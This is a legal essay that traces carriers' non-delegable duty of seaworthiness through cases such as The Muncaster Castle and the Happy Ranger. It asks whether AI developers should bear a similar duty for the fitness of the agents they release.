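# Should AI Developers Bear a Non-Delegable Duty for the Fitness of the Agents They Deploy?

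## What is a non-delegable duty, and how did carriers come to owe one?

A non-delegable duty is a legal duty whose holder may hire others to do the work but stays liable if they do it negligently. Employers owe such duties to their staff, hospitals to their patients, and carriers by sea (the shipowners or charterers who contract to carry goods) to the people whose cargo they carry. The carrier's duty concerns the fitness of the ship. It is a possible model for AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools to pursue a goal with limited human direction. A company that builds such an agent may use outside firms to help prepare it for release, and how far the company should be liable for their negligence is an open question.

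In a dispute that reached the Privy Council in 1937, a compass adjuster had negligently adjusted the compass of a ship called the *Thordoc*. The error made her unseaworthy, meaning unfit to meet the ordinary perils of her voyage and to carry her cargo safely. Cargo owners have no say in who adjusts a ship's compass, but most people would say a shipowner who hires a competent specialist to do it has been careful. The UK Supreme Court, in *Alize 1954 and another v Allianz Elementar Versicherungs AG and others* (2021), cited the *Thordoc* as an example of negligence that left a ship unseaworthy. The CML CMI Database, a collection of summaries of maritime judgments, lists the *Thordoc* among the authorities for holding a shipowner liable when an independent contractor (someone who undertakes to produce a result without becoming the hirer's employee) does the work badly. Under the ordinary rules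 of liability on land, the shipowner would probably not have been liable.

### The ordinary rules

Negligence is the default basis for liability. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell below the required standard, and that the breach caused a loss that was sufficiently foreseeable. Lawfare describes tort law, the law of civil wrongs, as imposing on everyone a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property, and notes that frontier AI developers already face considerable potential liability under it. But liability in negligence depends on the defendant's own conduct, so a defendant who took reasonable care is not liable.

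Under strict liability, that answer is not a defense. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) gives two American examples. Commercial sellers of defective products are liable for injuries from the products' foreseeable uses, and people who carry out unusual and highly dangerous activities are liable for foreseeable harm even when they have taken reasonable care.

Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong, typically an employer for a tort an employee commits in the course of the job. Lawyers disagree about whether it can apply to AI. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the American doctrine could plausibly extend to AI agents that act on behalf of their designers. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, takes a narrower view in its Legal Statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private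 law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The barrister Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, explains the Taskforce's reasoning that an AI has no legal personality and so cannot commit a tort for which someone else might be liable. A firm can still be vicariously liable for a human whose negligence led to the AI's harm.

Vicarious liability does not cover independent contractors, so a hirer is not ordinarily liable for their negligence. The CML CMI Database cites *Searle v Laverick* (1874), *Phillips v Britannia Hygienic Laundry* (1923), *Haseldine v Daw* (1941) and *Green v Fibreglass* (1958). Counsel for a shipowner relied on these cases to argue that a defendant who properly employs a contractor, particularly for technical work, is liable for the contractor's negligence only if it was apparent. A hirer who chooses the contractor carefully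 and acts on any negligence it can see is therefore not liable, and the victim can claim only against the contractor, who may be unable to pay. The House of Lords accepted that some defendants escape liability in this way. It also noted another line of cases, going back at least to one involving a railway company in 1848, in which defendants were held liable, and it saw no need to reconcile the two lines.

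Non-delegable duties account for that second line. The name is slightly misleading, because the holder may delegate the work as freely as anyone else, but not the liability. If a careful shipowner hires a competent adjuster who adjusts the ship's compass carelessly, the owner is not liable in negligence, because it chose a competent person, or vicariously, because the adjuster is not its employee. Under a non-delegable duty of care, the owner is liable because the adjuster was careless, but it would not be liable if everyone who worked on the compass had taken care. Strict liability would make the owner liable even then, if the compass had failed through a flaw that nobody could have found.

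These terms are not always used consistently. The CML CMI Database describes a carrier as "vicariously liable" for a contractor's workman, while the UK Supreme Court speaks of a failure in the carrier's own duty. On land, courts limit non-delegable duties to particular relationships and hazards, including the treatment of patients and operations that endanger people using a highway.

### From a promise of fitness to a duty of care

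Carriers' obligations began with a promise about the ship, rather than a duty of care. Girvin (2017), in *The Obligation of Seaworthiness*, finds this promise in English charterparties (contracts for the use of a ship) of the sixteenth century. In 1531 the owner of the *Cheritie* warranted that she was strong, staunch and properly supplied with masts, sails, anchors and ropes, and promised to provide eleven "good and able" mariners. By 1804 the promise no longer had to be written down. In *Lyon v Mells*, a claim for damages over some yarn, Lord Ellenborough held that the law implies a term that the carrier's vessel is tight and fit for the purpose for which he offers it to the public.

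*Steel v State Line* (1877) showed how demanding the term was. A badly fastened port in the ship's lowest deck, about a foot above the waterline, let in water that damaged a cargo of wheat during the voyage. The House of Lords held unanimously that the carrier owed an implied obligation to provide a seaworthy ship, and sent the case back to the Scottish court, which found that the ship had been unseaworthy. Lord Blackburn called the obligation a warranty. The owners could not escape liability by showing that they had done their best, because they had promised that the ship "should really be fit".

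Under a promise in those terms, delegation makes no difference. If the ship was unfit when she sailed and the cargo was lost or damaged as a result, the carrier paid, whether the fault lay with the owner, the crew, a repairer or nobody. Even a latent defect that reasonable care could not have discovered was no excuse. The question of whose carelessness counts against the carrier arises only when the duty is reduced from providing a fit ship to taking care that she is fit.

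The change came because the absolute promise had become easy to avoid. Lord Blackburn had qualified it with the words "unless something be stipulated which should prevent it", and during the nineteenth century shipowners put an increasingly wide range of exclusion clauses into their contracts. The UK Supreme Court recounts that the liner companies were strong enough to make cargo owners accept these clauses. The strictest duty in the law of carriage therefore protected cargo owners only where the carrier had not excluded it, so they pressed for an international remedy.

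The compromise that followed weakened the carrier's duty but made it harder to escape. The formula of "due diligence", meaning reasonable care and skill in the work, first appeared in a model bill of lading (the document that a carrier issues for goods and that usually contains the terms of carriage) adopted at a law reform conference in Liverpool in 1882. The US Harter Act of 1893 put the formula into legislation. Section 2 held carriers to due diligence in making the ship seaworthy. In return, Section 3 let a carrier that had exercised due diligence rely on a list of exceptions, including one for faults in the navigation or management of the ship. A carrier that had neglected the ship's fitness therefore could not use the crew's mistakes as a defence where that neglect had contributed to the loss.

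Judges then had to decide whether the formula required diligence only from shipowners, who could show it by hiring good people and giving them good equipment, or also from the people they hired. In *Dobell v Steamship Rossmore* (1895), a ship's carpenter had closed a porthole carelessly, cargo blocked access to it, and water came in during the voyage. The English Court of Appeal, applying Harter Act wording, held the owner liable. According to the CML CMI Database, the court thought that appointing a proper and competent agent to see to the ship was not enough, because the agent also had to be diligent. The US Supreme Court followed *Dobell* in 1901, in a case about port covers that the crew had failed to fasten securely. A federal court in New York had already stated a broader rule in *The Colima* (1897), requiring diligence "in the work itself" from anyone the owner had entrusted with fitting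 the ship for sea.

### The bargain in the Hague Rules

Australia and Canada passed statutes with the same formula in 1904 and 1910, and the delegates who negotiated the Hague Rules, the 1924 international convention on carriers' duties and defences, had all three Acts in front of them. Sir Norman Hill, who represented British shipowners, told the conference that if carriers had to bear the risk of negligent navigation, they would have to cover it through freight charges. He said cargo interests had come to agree that they could insure that risk more cheaply themselves. Hill was arguing for one side, but the UK Supreme Court accepted that the exception for the crew's errors in navigating or managing the ship was integral to the deal, as were the limits on the sum recoverable for each package and on the time for bringing a claim.

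Hill also explained why the duty applies at the start of the voyage. If a negligent pilot runs a ship onto the rocks, she becomes unseaworthy, so a duty to keep her seaworthy throughout the voyage would have made most of the carrier's exceptions worthless.

Under Article III rule 1, the carrier owes due diligence before the ship sails and as the voyage starts. The duty covers the ship's seaworthiness, her crew, equipment and supplies, and the condition of the holds and other spaces that will carry the goods. The Privy Council has read it as running from at least the beginning of loading until the ship sets out.

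Article IV rule 1 provides a matching defence, under which the carrier is not liable for loss resulting from unseaworthiness unless its own lack of due diligence caused the unseaworthiness. When unseaworthiness has caused a loss, the carrier must prove that it was diligent.

Article III rule 8 voids any term in the contract of carriage that relieves the carrier of liability for negligence or for failure in its Article III duties, or that reduces that liability in a way the Rules do not allow. Viscount Simonds later described the Rules as prescribing an "irreducible minimum" of responsibility. Shipowners lost the power to contract out of that minimum, and in exchange they were no longer bound by the absolute warranty.

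The carriers may have gained little from the exchange. In *Smith, Hogg v Black Sea and Baltic* (1939), quoted in the CML CMI Database, the Court of Appeal called the reduction in the shipowner's duty "more apparent than real". When a ship is unseaworthy, somebody who worked on her was usually careless, and true latent defects are rare. But the reduction is small only if everybody's carelessness counts against the carrier. If the Rules had required only that owners take personal care in choosing staff and contractors, the reduction would have been very large, since owners seldom tighten bolts or adjust compasses themselves.

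In *The Muncaster Castle* (1961), the House of Lords settled the point about independent contractors in the cargo owner's favour. Sixty years later the UK Supreme Court said that "non-delegable duty" was a useful summary of that decision, and that a carrier "cannot contract out of that responsibility by delegation". More than 95 states have ratified the Hague Rules or their amended version, the Hague-Visby Rules, and contracts often adopt them where the law does not impose them.

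### The duty proposed for AI developers

A corresponding duty for AI, the fitness duty, would require a developer to exercise due diligence before releasing an agent to make it fit for the uses the developer offers it for. If anyone the developer used for that work was negligent and harm followed, the developer would be liable, even if it had chosen them carefully.

The developer is the company that trains and releases the model or agent. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the few that dominate frontier AI. The deployer, such as a bank or a hospital, uses the agent in a product or business. A developer that sells its own agent directly to the public is both.

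The Taskforce reads English law as already placing a non-delegable duty on some deployers. Its draft statement did not discuss such duties, the law firm Mills & Reeve notes, but the final 2026 statement does. Mandagere reports the statement's example of a National Health Service trust that buys a diagnostic AI tool and uses it on patients. The trust cannot escape liability by blaming the tool's developer for a defect, because diagnosis is part of the care for which the trust has assumed responsibility. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) adds that a party in this position is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. The statement does not bind courts, though they may well find it persuasive. The fitness duty would place a similar responsibility on the company that made the agent, one step up the supply chain.

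Nobody appears to have published a proposal in these terms, and no known statute or ruling applies the seaworthiness rule to AI developers. Several writers have come close. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) starts from agency law, under which liability extends to decisions about selecting, training and overseeing an agent. It suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Ramakrishnan defends ordinary negligence as the main basis of developers' liability, but would add a doctrine that lets some claimants reach a jury by showing only that the model malfunctioned. Afroze's proposal for insuring agentic AI draws on shipowners' mutual insurance clubs. So and Sooksripaisarnkit discuss seaworthiness and AI together, but only for autonomous ships.

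Applying the carrier's rule to AI developers would also require a different legal basis. A carrier owes due diligence under a contract of carriage to people with an interest in a known cargo. An AI agent may injure a stranger who has never dealt with its developer, so a fitness duty that protected strangers would have to arise in tort or by statute.

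## Why was a shipowner liable for nuts that a repairer left loose?

The case that settled whether carriers are liable for the carelessness of independent contractors concerned a cargo of canned ox tongue. The courts found only one person careless, a fitter who had not tightened some nuts properly. The judgment was for only £974 plus interest and costs, according to the marine insurer Gard's *The Court of Appeal re-affirms the law on exercise of due diligence* (2009).

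### The survey and the leak

Early in 1953 the Lancashire Shipping Company's ship, the *Muncaster Castle*, went through a special survey and an annual load line survey. The surveyors came from Lloyd's Register, a classification society, which inspects ships and certifies their condition. Their job included examining the storm valves in the scupper pipes, which drain water over the side. The valves sat behind inspection covers held on by nuts. According to the CML CMI Database's summary of the trial, the shipowner's marine superintendent instructed a competent firm of ship repairers to open the covers for the surveyors and close them afterwards.

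The repair firm's fitter had to tighten the nuts carefully and in the correct order, but left them uneven or too slack. The ship then sailed from the UK to Australia, and by the time it reached Sydney the nuts had worked so loose that seawater striking its side could get in. In May it loaded cases of tongue there, 150 according to Quimbee's *Riverstone Meat Co. v. Lancashire Shipping Co*, and then met heavy weather on the way to London. Water entered one of the lower holds and damaged 113 of the cases.

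The Riverstone Meat Company, which held the bill of lading, sued under the Hague Rules over the loose nuts. It also alleged that the hold was badly designed, that the crew had stowed the cargo badly, and that the crew should have found the water by taking soundings. The trial judge rejected the first two of these additional complaints and tentatively thought that the nautical fault exception would cover the third, so the claim depended on the nuts.

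The two sides agreed on almost everything about the nuts. The shipowner admitted that the ship had been unseaworthy, and Riverstone accepted that the shipowner had exercised due diligence unless the law made it responsible for the fitter. The repair firm was reputable and the superintendent was competent. The superintendent had not watched the fitter at work, but ordinary prudent practice did not require anyone to stand over a skilled man doing a routine job, and neither looking at the nuts nor tapping them with a spanner would have revealed the fault. The courts could therefore decide whether the shipowner was responsible for the fitter without any suspicion that the owner had hired cheaply or supervised badly.

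### The shipowner's case

The trial judge found for the shipowner in 1958. He relied on *Angliss* (1927), in which Mr Justice Wright had held that a carrier is not liable for a shipbuilder's concealed bad work. Wright had reasoned that an absolute promise of seaworthiness suited the days when ships were simple, but that the operator of a complicated modern ship has to depend on other people's expertise. He thought the Hague Rules required due diligence instead because carrying goods and building ships are different trades. The trial judge extended this reasoning to repairs. He also thought that Riverstone's reading would turn the new duty back into the old absolute warranty, except for the rare defect that no amount of care by anyone could have revealed.

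The Court of Appeal agreed in 1959 and gave the fullest version of the argument, which the CML CMI Database also summarises. Article III requires the carrier to exercise due diligence, and the judges refused to read into it a promise that everyone else had exercised it too. The matching defence in Article IV refers to a want of diligence "on the part of the carrier". The judges saw no practical difference between due diligence and the reasonable care that the law expects of anyone looking after another person's goods. They treated what reasonable care requires as a question of fact, and reasoned that a prudent owner would give a technical job to a technician.

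Riverstone replied that the owner had delegated its duty to the repairers and had to accept their negligence as its own. The Court of Appeal thought this misused the word "delegation", because a company delegates when it appoints somebody to stand in its place. The superintendent stood in the owner's place when dealing with the repairers, so the owner would have been liable if he had been careless. The repairers were carrying on their own trade and did not represent the owner, which had given them a job but kept its obligation to be careful about the ship. The court thought the owner had performed its duty by choosing a good firm and appointing a competent man to oversee it.

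The court concluded from this that a carrier having a ship built or repaired, or parts supplied for her, has exercised due diligence if it engaged a reputable contractor, arranged for its own representative to superintend the work properly, and can show that the representative was diligent. The court did not extend this protection to the negligence of stevedores, which could count as the carrier's because loading cargo is part of the carrier's ordinary business. Pleading reliance on experts would also not help a defendant when the task needed no expertise, such as clearing snow from a step.

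The judges also worried that Riverstone's argument would make carriers liable for too much. They thought that if a carrier was automatically responsible for a careless repairer's fault, it was also responsible for the faults of the original builder, every earlier repairer and every supplier of a spare part. A company that had bought its ship second-hand would be liable for work done years before by people it had never heard of, and could hardly ever show that it had been diligent.

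This is a serious argument, and arguably the more natural reading of the words, but it depended on a boundary between specialised work and the carrier's own business that was hard to draw. Lord Justice Willmer noted that the ship's engineers could have put the covers back themselves, which made the task look like ordinary ship's business. He still classed it as specialist work, because it was incidental to a survey that the owner had properly given to specialists. Tightening the same nuts could therefore count as either kind of work, depending on whether one looked at the task or at the project it belonged to. The court also accepted that the result would have been different if the owner had employed the fitter directly. It declined to formulate a test for distinguishing performance from delegation, which it considered neither necessary nor desirable.

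The Court of Appeal's approach could give future cargo owners some protection. Standards of care change with experience, and now that everyone knew what a badly tightened cover could do, a shipowner who left a fitter unsupervised might fail to prove due diligence the next time. But the cargo owner whose loss revealed the danger would still bear that loss.

### Why the Law Lords reversed

Riverstone appealed to the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, which ruled for the cargo owner shortly before Christmas 1960. All five judges agreed on the result, and each gave his own reasons, which Gard describes as unusual and a sign of the case's importance.

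The Lords thought the lower courts should not have started with *Angliss*, decided in 1927, because the phrase "due diligence to make the ship seaworthy" was more than thirty years older. The delegates who drafted the Hague Rules borrowed the phrase and chose not to define it. According to the CML CMI Database, the Lords inferred that the delegates meant it to keep the meaning courts had regularly given it. The question was then how courts had interpreted the phrase before 1924.

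The Lords regarded *The Rossmore*, the 1895 case about the carelessly closed porthole, as decisive. The court had required diligence from the owner or from "the agents whom [it] employs to see to the seaworthiness of the ship". The Lords thought those words were wide enough to include any agent the shipowner used for that purpose.

The American authority, *The Colima* (Southern District of New York, 1897), arose from a much worse accident. The steamship capsized off the Mexican coast in May 1895 with about 209 people aboard, of whom 29 or 30 survived. She was narrow for her depth and needed plenty of heavy cargo low in the hold, but the people who loaded her put too little there and stacked more than forty tons of lumber on her top deck. The judge found that the storm was no worse than a steamer should be ready for, and blamed the loading. A stevedore had loaded her under the direction of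 the master and the first mate, and the company's superintendent ashore believed that she was safe.

The judge rejected the company's defense under the Harter Act. He reasoned that if the Act required only careful hiring, owners could escape all responsibility for seaworthiness "by merely employing agents of good repute". The Southern District of New York then allowed the company to cap its total liability at the $23,846.58 it had earned in freight, under a separate statute that protected owners who had no personal knowledge of the fault.

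Other American courts followed the same rule. In *Nord-Deutscher Lloyd v. President of Insurance Co. of North America*, a federal appeal court applied it to a lighter, or harbour barge, whose leaking seams had made it capsize with a cargo of corn in clear weather and almost smooth water. The opinion (Brawley, 1901) required diligence in the work "and not merely in the selection of agents", since otherwise "any responsibility would be frittered away". In the US Supreme Court that same year, Chief Justice Fuller wrote that the law drew no distinction "founded on the character of the servants employed".

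These cases support the Lords less fully than their broad language suggests. The carpenter in *The Rossmore* worked for the ship. Fuller referred to "servants", the old legal term for employees. In *The Colima* the master and mate were the owner's own officers, and the stevedore acted under their orders. None of the three involved an independent repair firm, and the Court of Appeal had distinguished many of the authorities for that reason. The *Thordoc* was a closer precedent, because her compass adjuster was an outside specialist. But the older decisions mattered chiefly for their reasoning. If the work must be done with diligence, it is hard to see why it should matter who employs the worker.

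Uniformity between countries also supported holding the shipowner liable. A bill of lading issued in Sydney may come before a court in London or New York. The Lords found that American, Canadian and New Zealand judges had read the phrase consistently. A Canadian court had recently called the duty absolute except for latent defects, and had applied it to the carrier and its servants and agents. An English decision for the shipowner would have made the outcome of a cargo claim depend on where the cargo owner sued.

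The Lords were especially unimpressed by the boundary that the Court of Appeal had tried to draw. They thought it would defeat the purpose of the legislation if a shipowner answered for repairs by its own staff but not for repairs by a contractor. They also could not see how to distinguish between contractors or between kinds of repair. Counsel had suggested no criterion, and there were so many possible ones that the Lords concluded the carrier's obligation had to require diligence in the repair "by whomsoever it may be done".

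Lord Keith added the practical point that cargo owners no longer had the absolute warranty, and would struggle to get any remedy for unseaworthiness if the carrier could defend a claim by showing that it had hired a reputable contractor. Riverstone had no contract with the repair firm and no say in choosing it.

Lord Hodson rejected the shipowner's argument from specialisation. He agreed that ships had become more complicated, but did not see why that should earn their owners a more lenient reading of the Rules. The Lords largely accepted the shipowner's other objection, that this liability would revive the absolute warranty. Lord Keith's definition of a latent defect shows how little the new duty differed from the old. He considered a defect in repair work latent only if it did not come from negligent workmanship by the repairers or the people they employ. The owner could not see the loose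 nuts, but they were not a latent defect, because the fitter could have avoided them by doing his job properly.

The Lords did not accept that their ruling would make a carrier liable without limit for the work of shipbuilders and past owners. A carrier is responsible for work on a ship only once the ship comes into the carrier's "orbit", meaning its ownership, service or control. The carrier already owned the *Muncaster Castle* when the fitter worked on it.

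### The work or the worker

Lord Radcliffe, the most candid of the five, did not find it easy to choose between the two sides on the natural meaning of the words, leaving the earlier authorities aside. The shipowner's reading would have fitted a duty of due diligence to see that the ship *is made* seaworthy, which is a duty to organise and oversee. Article III speaks of due diligence to *make* her seaworthy, which sounds like a duty covering the work itself. But the reading put forward by Riverstone, the cargo owner, also strained the grammar, because it counted other people's acts as the carrier's diligence even though those acts were not legally the carrier's. Lord Radcliffe thought that general considerations favoured Riverstone. His admission suggests that the text did not dictate the result, which also depended on precedent and policy.

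The Court of Appeal had asked what the fitter's relationship to the carrier was. Lord Radcliffe asked instead what had gone wrong with the ship, and whether anybody the carrier had "implicated" in making her seaworthy had been careless about it. In his words, "It is the work itself that delimits the area of the obligation". On this approach, a court traces the unseaworthiness back to a particular piece of work. If the carrier had that work done as part of preparing the ship, the carrier is liable for carelessness in it, whether the careless person was an officer, a supervising agent, a contractor or a subcontractor.

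Lord Keith reached the same conclusion for different reasons. He regarded the carrier's obligation as personal and inescapable, a matter of statutory duty rather than vicarious liability. If the repairers failed to do with due diligence what the statute required of the carrier, the carrier had failed in its own duty. He applied this to sub-contractors whom the repairers brought aboard, unless, in some very exceptional case, they were there without the carrier's express or implied authority.

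Both courts agreed that the duty was personal and that the carrier could not get rid of it, and the Court of Appeal said so explicitly. They disagreed about what the duty required. If the carrier must arrange the work carefully, it meets the duty by hiring and supervising well. If it must prepare the ship carefully, hiring and supervising are only ways of doing that, and the carrier is in breach when the person it hired is careless. The word "non-delegable" does not settle which of these duties a legislature has in mind. A legislature that wanted to impose the second on another industry would do well to say so expressly.

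Carriers tried to undo the decision by treaty. Euro-Marine's account of the amendments that became the Hague-Visby Rules describes a "Muncaster Castle Amendment" that the Comité Maritime International, the private body behind the revision, adopted in Stockholm in 1963. Like the Court of Appeal's rule, it would have excused a carrier that had diligently chosen a reputable independent contractor. States rejected the amendment at the later diplomatic conference.

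### Reasons that would hold outside shipping

Much of the Lords' reasoning is specific to maritime law. The argument from *The Rossmore* and *The Colima* works only where lawmakers have borrowed a phrase that courts had already interpreted, and no phrase about preparing an AI agent for release has that history. Uniformity mattered because many states had agreed to one text. Lord Keith's point about lost remedies also relies partly on the bargain in the Rules, in which cargo owners gave up an absolute warranty that a stranger injured by an AI agent never had.

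The Lords said that tort cases did not help in interpreting Article III of the Rules, including *Wilsons & Clyde Coal v English* (1938), a leading authority on an employer's duty to its workers. Yet they also drew on a passage in *Wilsons* that had used the Hague Rules as an example of an obligation that nobody discharges merely by taking care to appoint an expert, so the two fields are not entirely separate. By the same reasoning, however, a decision on the Rules cannot settle the law of tort, and a court asked to impose the same duty on AI developers would need reasons of its own.

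The worry in *The Colima*, that a company could escape responsibility by hiring contractors, applies to any business that uses them for safety work, not just shipowners. The judge overstated it, at least as an answer to the Court of Appeal's later test, because that test still required an owner to choose contractors well, supervise them, and answer for a careless supervisor. The owner escaped liability only for carelessness that supervision would not catch, but that may be a large category in technical work.

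The Lords' objection to distinguishing between employees and independent contractors also applies outside shipping, but in a narrower form. Courts on land draw that distinction all the time, but it creates bad incentives when a company can choose which kind of worker to use. Suppose one AI developer has its own staff test an agent for dangerous behaviour, and another buys the same tests from an outside firm. If a tester in each case carelessly misses the same fault, the first developer would be liable for the tester's negligence and the second might not be. This would reward developers for outsourcing tests, regardless of whether outsourcing improved safety.

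In his judgment in the lighter case, Brawley gave a further reason, based on control. He reasoned that an owner can inspect a vessel's preparation before she sails but must leave her navigation to people at sea and in foreign ports, so it made sense to be strict about preparation. The same contrast exists wherever a company finishes a product itself and then loses sight of it. AI developers would fit that description to the extent that they control what happens before release.

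The need for a remedy is harder to weigh. It was not very pressing in *The Muncaster Castle*, since a reputable ship-repairing firm could probably have paid the £974. It would matter more where the victim cannot identify the careless contractor, or where the contractor has no money. Someone harmed by an AI agent may well have no way of knowing which outside firm labelled the training data or ran a particular test. This is an inference from how such products are made, and the Lords did not have such cases in mind.

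Finally, specialisation does not make it clear who should be liable in any field. The trial judge and Lord Hodson both started from the fact that ships had become too complicated for one company to understand alone, but they drew opposite conclusions. A shipowner that cannot check its repairers' work has some claim to sympathy, but a cargo owner is even less able to check it.

### The 2021 restatement

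According to Gard, nobody seriously challenged the decision for about forty years. Carriers preferred to argue that their own facts were different. A more ambitious challenge reached the UK Supreme Court in 2021. A ship's master and second officer had prepared a defective plan for leaving port, and the owners argued that this was not a failure of diligence by the owners themselves.

They accepted *The Muncaster Castle* as the leading authority, but said that calling the duty "non-delegable" hid the real question of what steps a carrier has to take. They argued that a carrier should employ competent navigating officers, instruct them properly in passage planning, and audit their performance regularly. Beyond that, they said, navigation belongs to the master, because it involves professional judgment, often about local conditions at the time, and an owner ashore is in no position to second-guess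 it whenever a ship is about to leave port.

The argument closely resembles the Court of Appeal's 1959 test. Under both, choosing people carefully and having a proper system of oversight would have been enough to prove diligence. The argument had also become more attractive since then, because large companies now manage safety mainly through written procedures, training and audits, and it would have let them prove diligence by showing that the procedures were good.

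The Supreme Court called this argument about due diligence "novel and unsound" and rejected it. It accepted that a carrier must have systems for proper passage planning and provide a competent crew. These are only parts of the obligation, so a carrier can do both and still be in breach. The Hague Rules list properly manning the ship and making her seaworthy as separate duties, so a carrier with an excellent crew is still liable when a crew member carelessly leaves the ship unfit to sail.

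The court also rejected the argument about navigators' professional skill. Much of the work that makes a ship seaworthy requires expertise the carrier lacks, so carriers entrust it to skilled people such as specialist repairers, or engine manufacturers for work on the main engine. The court saw no reason to treat navigators differently.

The officers were the owners' employees, so the court did not need to address independent contractors. It still restated the rule on them, with approval and in general terms. The work of making the vessel seaworthy must be done with due diligence, whoever does it. The owners had tried to separate what the officers did as navigators from what the carrier did as carrier. In the court's view, navigators, managers, engineers and ship repairers all act as the carrier when it entrusts them with making the ship seaworthy, and the carrier is responsible for any loss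 their lack of diligence causes.

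## Where does a carrier's responsibility for other people's work stop?

A carrier chooses only some of the people who work on a ship. The UK Supreme Court held carriers responsible for everyone they entrust with making a ship seaworthy, but accepted that this responsibility does not cover all carelessness. A carrier is not liable for hidden bad work done before it had the ship, for functions that belong to somebody else, or for defects that could not have been found with reasonable care. It may also not be liable for parts that a supplier sells from general stock, but this is unsettled. A carrier must still take care over what it receives, and in 2006 one carrier lost a claim for more than $2 million because it had not.

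### Work done before the carrier had the ship

In *W. Angliss & Co. (Australia) Proprietary, Ltd. v. P. & O. Steam* (1927), fuel oil had tainted a cargo on a P&O ship. The headnote in Lloyd's Law Reports records that an angle bar was defective in design and fitting, and that some of the shipbuilders' men had done poor work. The carrier had employed diligent and competent inspectors at the yard. The cargo owner argued that the carrier should answer for the builders and their workmen as if they were its agents.

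Mr Justice Wright gave two reasons for refusing to hold the carrier liable for the builders' workmen. First, builders plainly do not work for a carrier that buys or charters the ship later, and he thought it illogical to treat a carrier more harshly because it had ordered the ship itself. Second, he could not see where the liability would end. Builders buy steel, castings, pumps and proprietary machines from other firms, so a carrier that answered for the builders' workmen might have to answer for those firms' workmen too. He called this "an almost unlimited retrogression".

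In *The Muncaster Castle* the House of Lords kept Wright's result but limited it to work done before the ship enters the carrier's orbit. According to the CML CMI Database's summary of the speeches, Lord Keith said that a carrier generally cannot make a ship seaworthy until it has one. Builders therefore cannot be doing the carrier's work, however careless they are.

This limit disadvantages cargo owners. Water that enters through a builder's bad joint does the same damage as water that enters through a repairer's, and the cargo owner is no better able to find and sue the builder than the repairer. The justification is that the carrier had no part in the building work, and that if courts ignored this, they would have no principled place to end the carrier's responsibility.

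The carrier has its own duty when it takes the ship over. Lord Radcliffe described it as a duty to make sure "by careful and skilled inspection" that the ship is fit, and to put right anything "fairly discoverable" that is lacking. The CML CMI Database's summary of the *Muncaster Castle* trial lists Wright's earlier examples of what this might involve. A carrier ordering a ship must engage reputable builders and take all reasonable precautions, such as requiring the builders to satisfy a classification society, taking advice from naval architects and employing skilled inspectors. A carrier buying an existing ship might need surveys showing that the ship is fit for its intended service.

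A carrier that has done all this can still be liable if its inspector negligently passes bad work that he saw, and perhaps if he passes bad work that he should have seen. The duty to inspect is non-delegable, so a carrier cannot meet it simply by choosing a good inspector.

### A hook that nobody had tested

The *Happy Ranger*, a new heavy-lift ship, sailed on 16 February 1998, the day its builders delivered it. On 11 March, at Porto Marghera in Italy, its two cranes lifted an 833-tonne cylinder, part of a gas plant for Saudi Arabia, from a low loader. As they began to swing it aboard, a hook on the aft crane broke and the cylinder fell. Nobody was seriously hurt, but repairs and related costs came to more than $2 million. The contract of carriage incorporated the Hague-Visby Rules, and the cargo's owners and manufacturers sued the shipowner.

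Gloster, the trial judge in *Parsons Corporation & Ors v CV Scheepvaartonderneming Happy Ranger* (2006), traces the hook through a series of firms much like the one Wright had feared. A foundry cast it, with defects, for a crane maker. The crane maker supplied a shipyard, which was building the ship under a subcontract from another yard. Lloyd's Register, the classification society, worked for the foundry, the crane maker and the shipyard in turn, and issued certificates at various stages. The shipowner was a one-ship company that acted through Mammoet, a specialist in heavy lifting.

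Mammoet had made one important design decision itself. It replaced the single hook originally planned for each crane, rated at 500 tonnes, with two hooks rated at 250 tonnes each, simply because 250 is half of 500.

That reasoning holds only when both hooks hang straight down. If they spread apart, each pulls partly sideways, and the sideways part does no lifting. A hook carrying a load T at an angle θ from the vertical provides an upward force of only T cos θ. If two hooks lift a weight W, then 2T cos θ = W, so each carries W/(2 cos θ).

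The cranes were rated to lift 400 tonnes, but a crane could overload its hooks without exceeding that weight. At 400 tonnes, each hook carries 200 tonnes at 0°, 213 at 20° and 231 at 30°. It reaches its rated limit of 250 tonnes at 36.9°, and at 45°, the widest angle that operators use in practice, it would carry 283 tonnes.

The same arithmetic undermined the testing. A proof test loads equipment beyond what it will bear in use, so that weak equipment breaks before anybody relies on it. Lloyd's Register required a test of the crane at 110% of its rating, or 440 tonnes, and in early February the crane maker lifted a barge of about that weight. A single hook would have borne the whole load, so the lift would have tested it along with the crane. With two hooks, the load on each depended on an angle that nobody calculated at the time. A later estimate of 12.7° gives about 225.5 tonnes on each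 hook, and Gloster thought the true load was probably between 210 and 215 tonnes.

A proper test would have put at least 275 tonnes on each hook. The load should have been 325 tonnes, because Gloster held that the removable hooks counted as "loose gear" under Lloyd's Register's rules. The barge test had not reached the hooks' ordinary working limit. Both sides' metallurgists agreed that the hook broke under the heaviest load it had ever carried, so a test at 250 tonnes would have broken it before it lifted the cylinder.

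### What the owner escaped, and why it still lost

The claimants argued that the ship had entered the owner's orbit well before delivery. Mammoet's representative, Captain Alblas, visited the yard almost every day and watched the barge tests. The ship's master had been aboard since November or December, and Mammoet had begun drawing up plans for this lift by mid-December. If the argument had succeeded, the owner would have had to answer for negligence by the crane maker, the yards and Lloyd's Register while the ship was still being tested.

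Gloster rejected the argument because the shipbuilding contract let the owner inspect the ship and give advice, but left the builder responsible for building it. The builder could run tests without the owner's representative and refuse even minor modifications the owner requested, and ownership and risk passed only on delivery. Early involvement by a buyer was also normal, since buyers commonly put officers aboard early to learn about a ship, and a difficult lift needs months of planning. She held that, until delivery, the owner was entitled to leave the testing to the crane maker and Lloyd's Register.

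This makes the limit depend heavily on a contract that cargo owners are not party to. A buyer could keep a yard's mistakes outside its orbit by leaving responsibility with the builder for as long as possible, even while the buyer's own staff were present at the crane. But winning this point did not help the *Happy Ranger*'s owner, because Gloster went on to consider what the owner should have done once the ship was its own.

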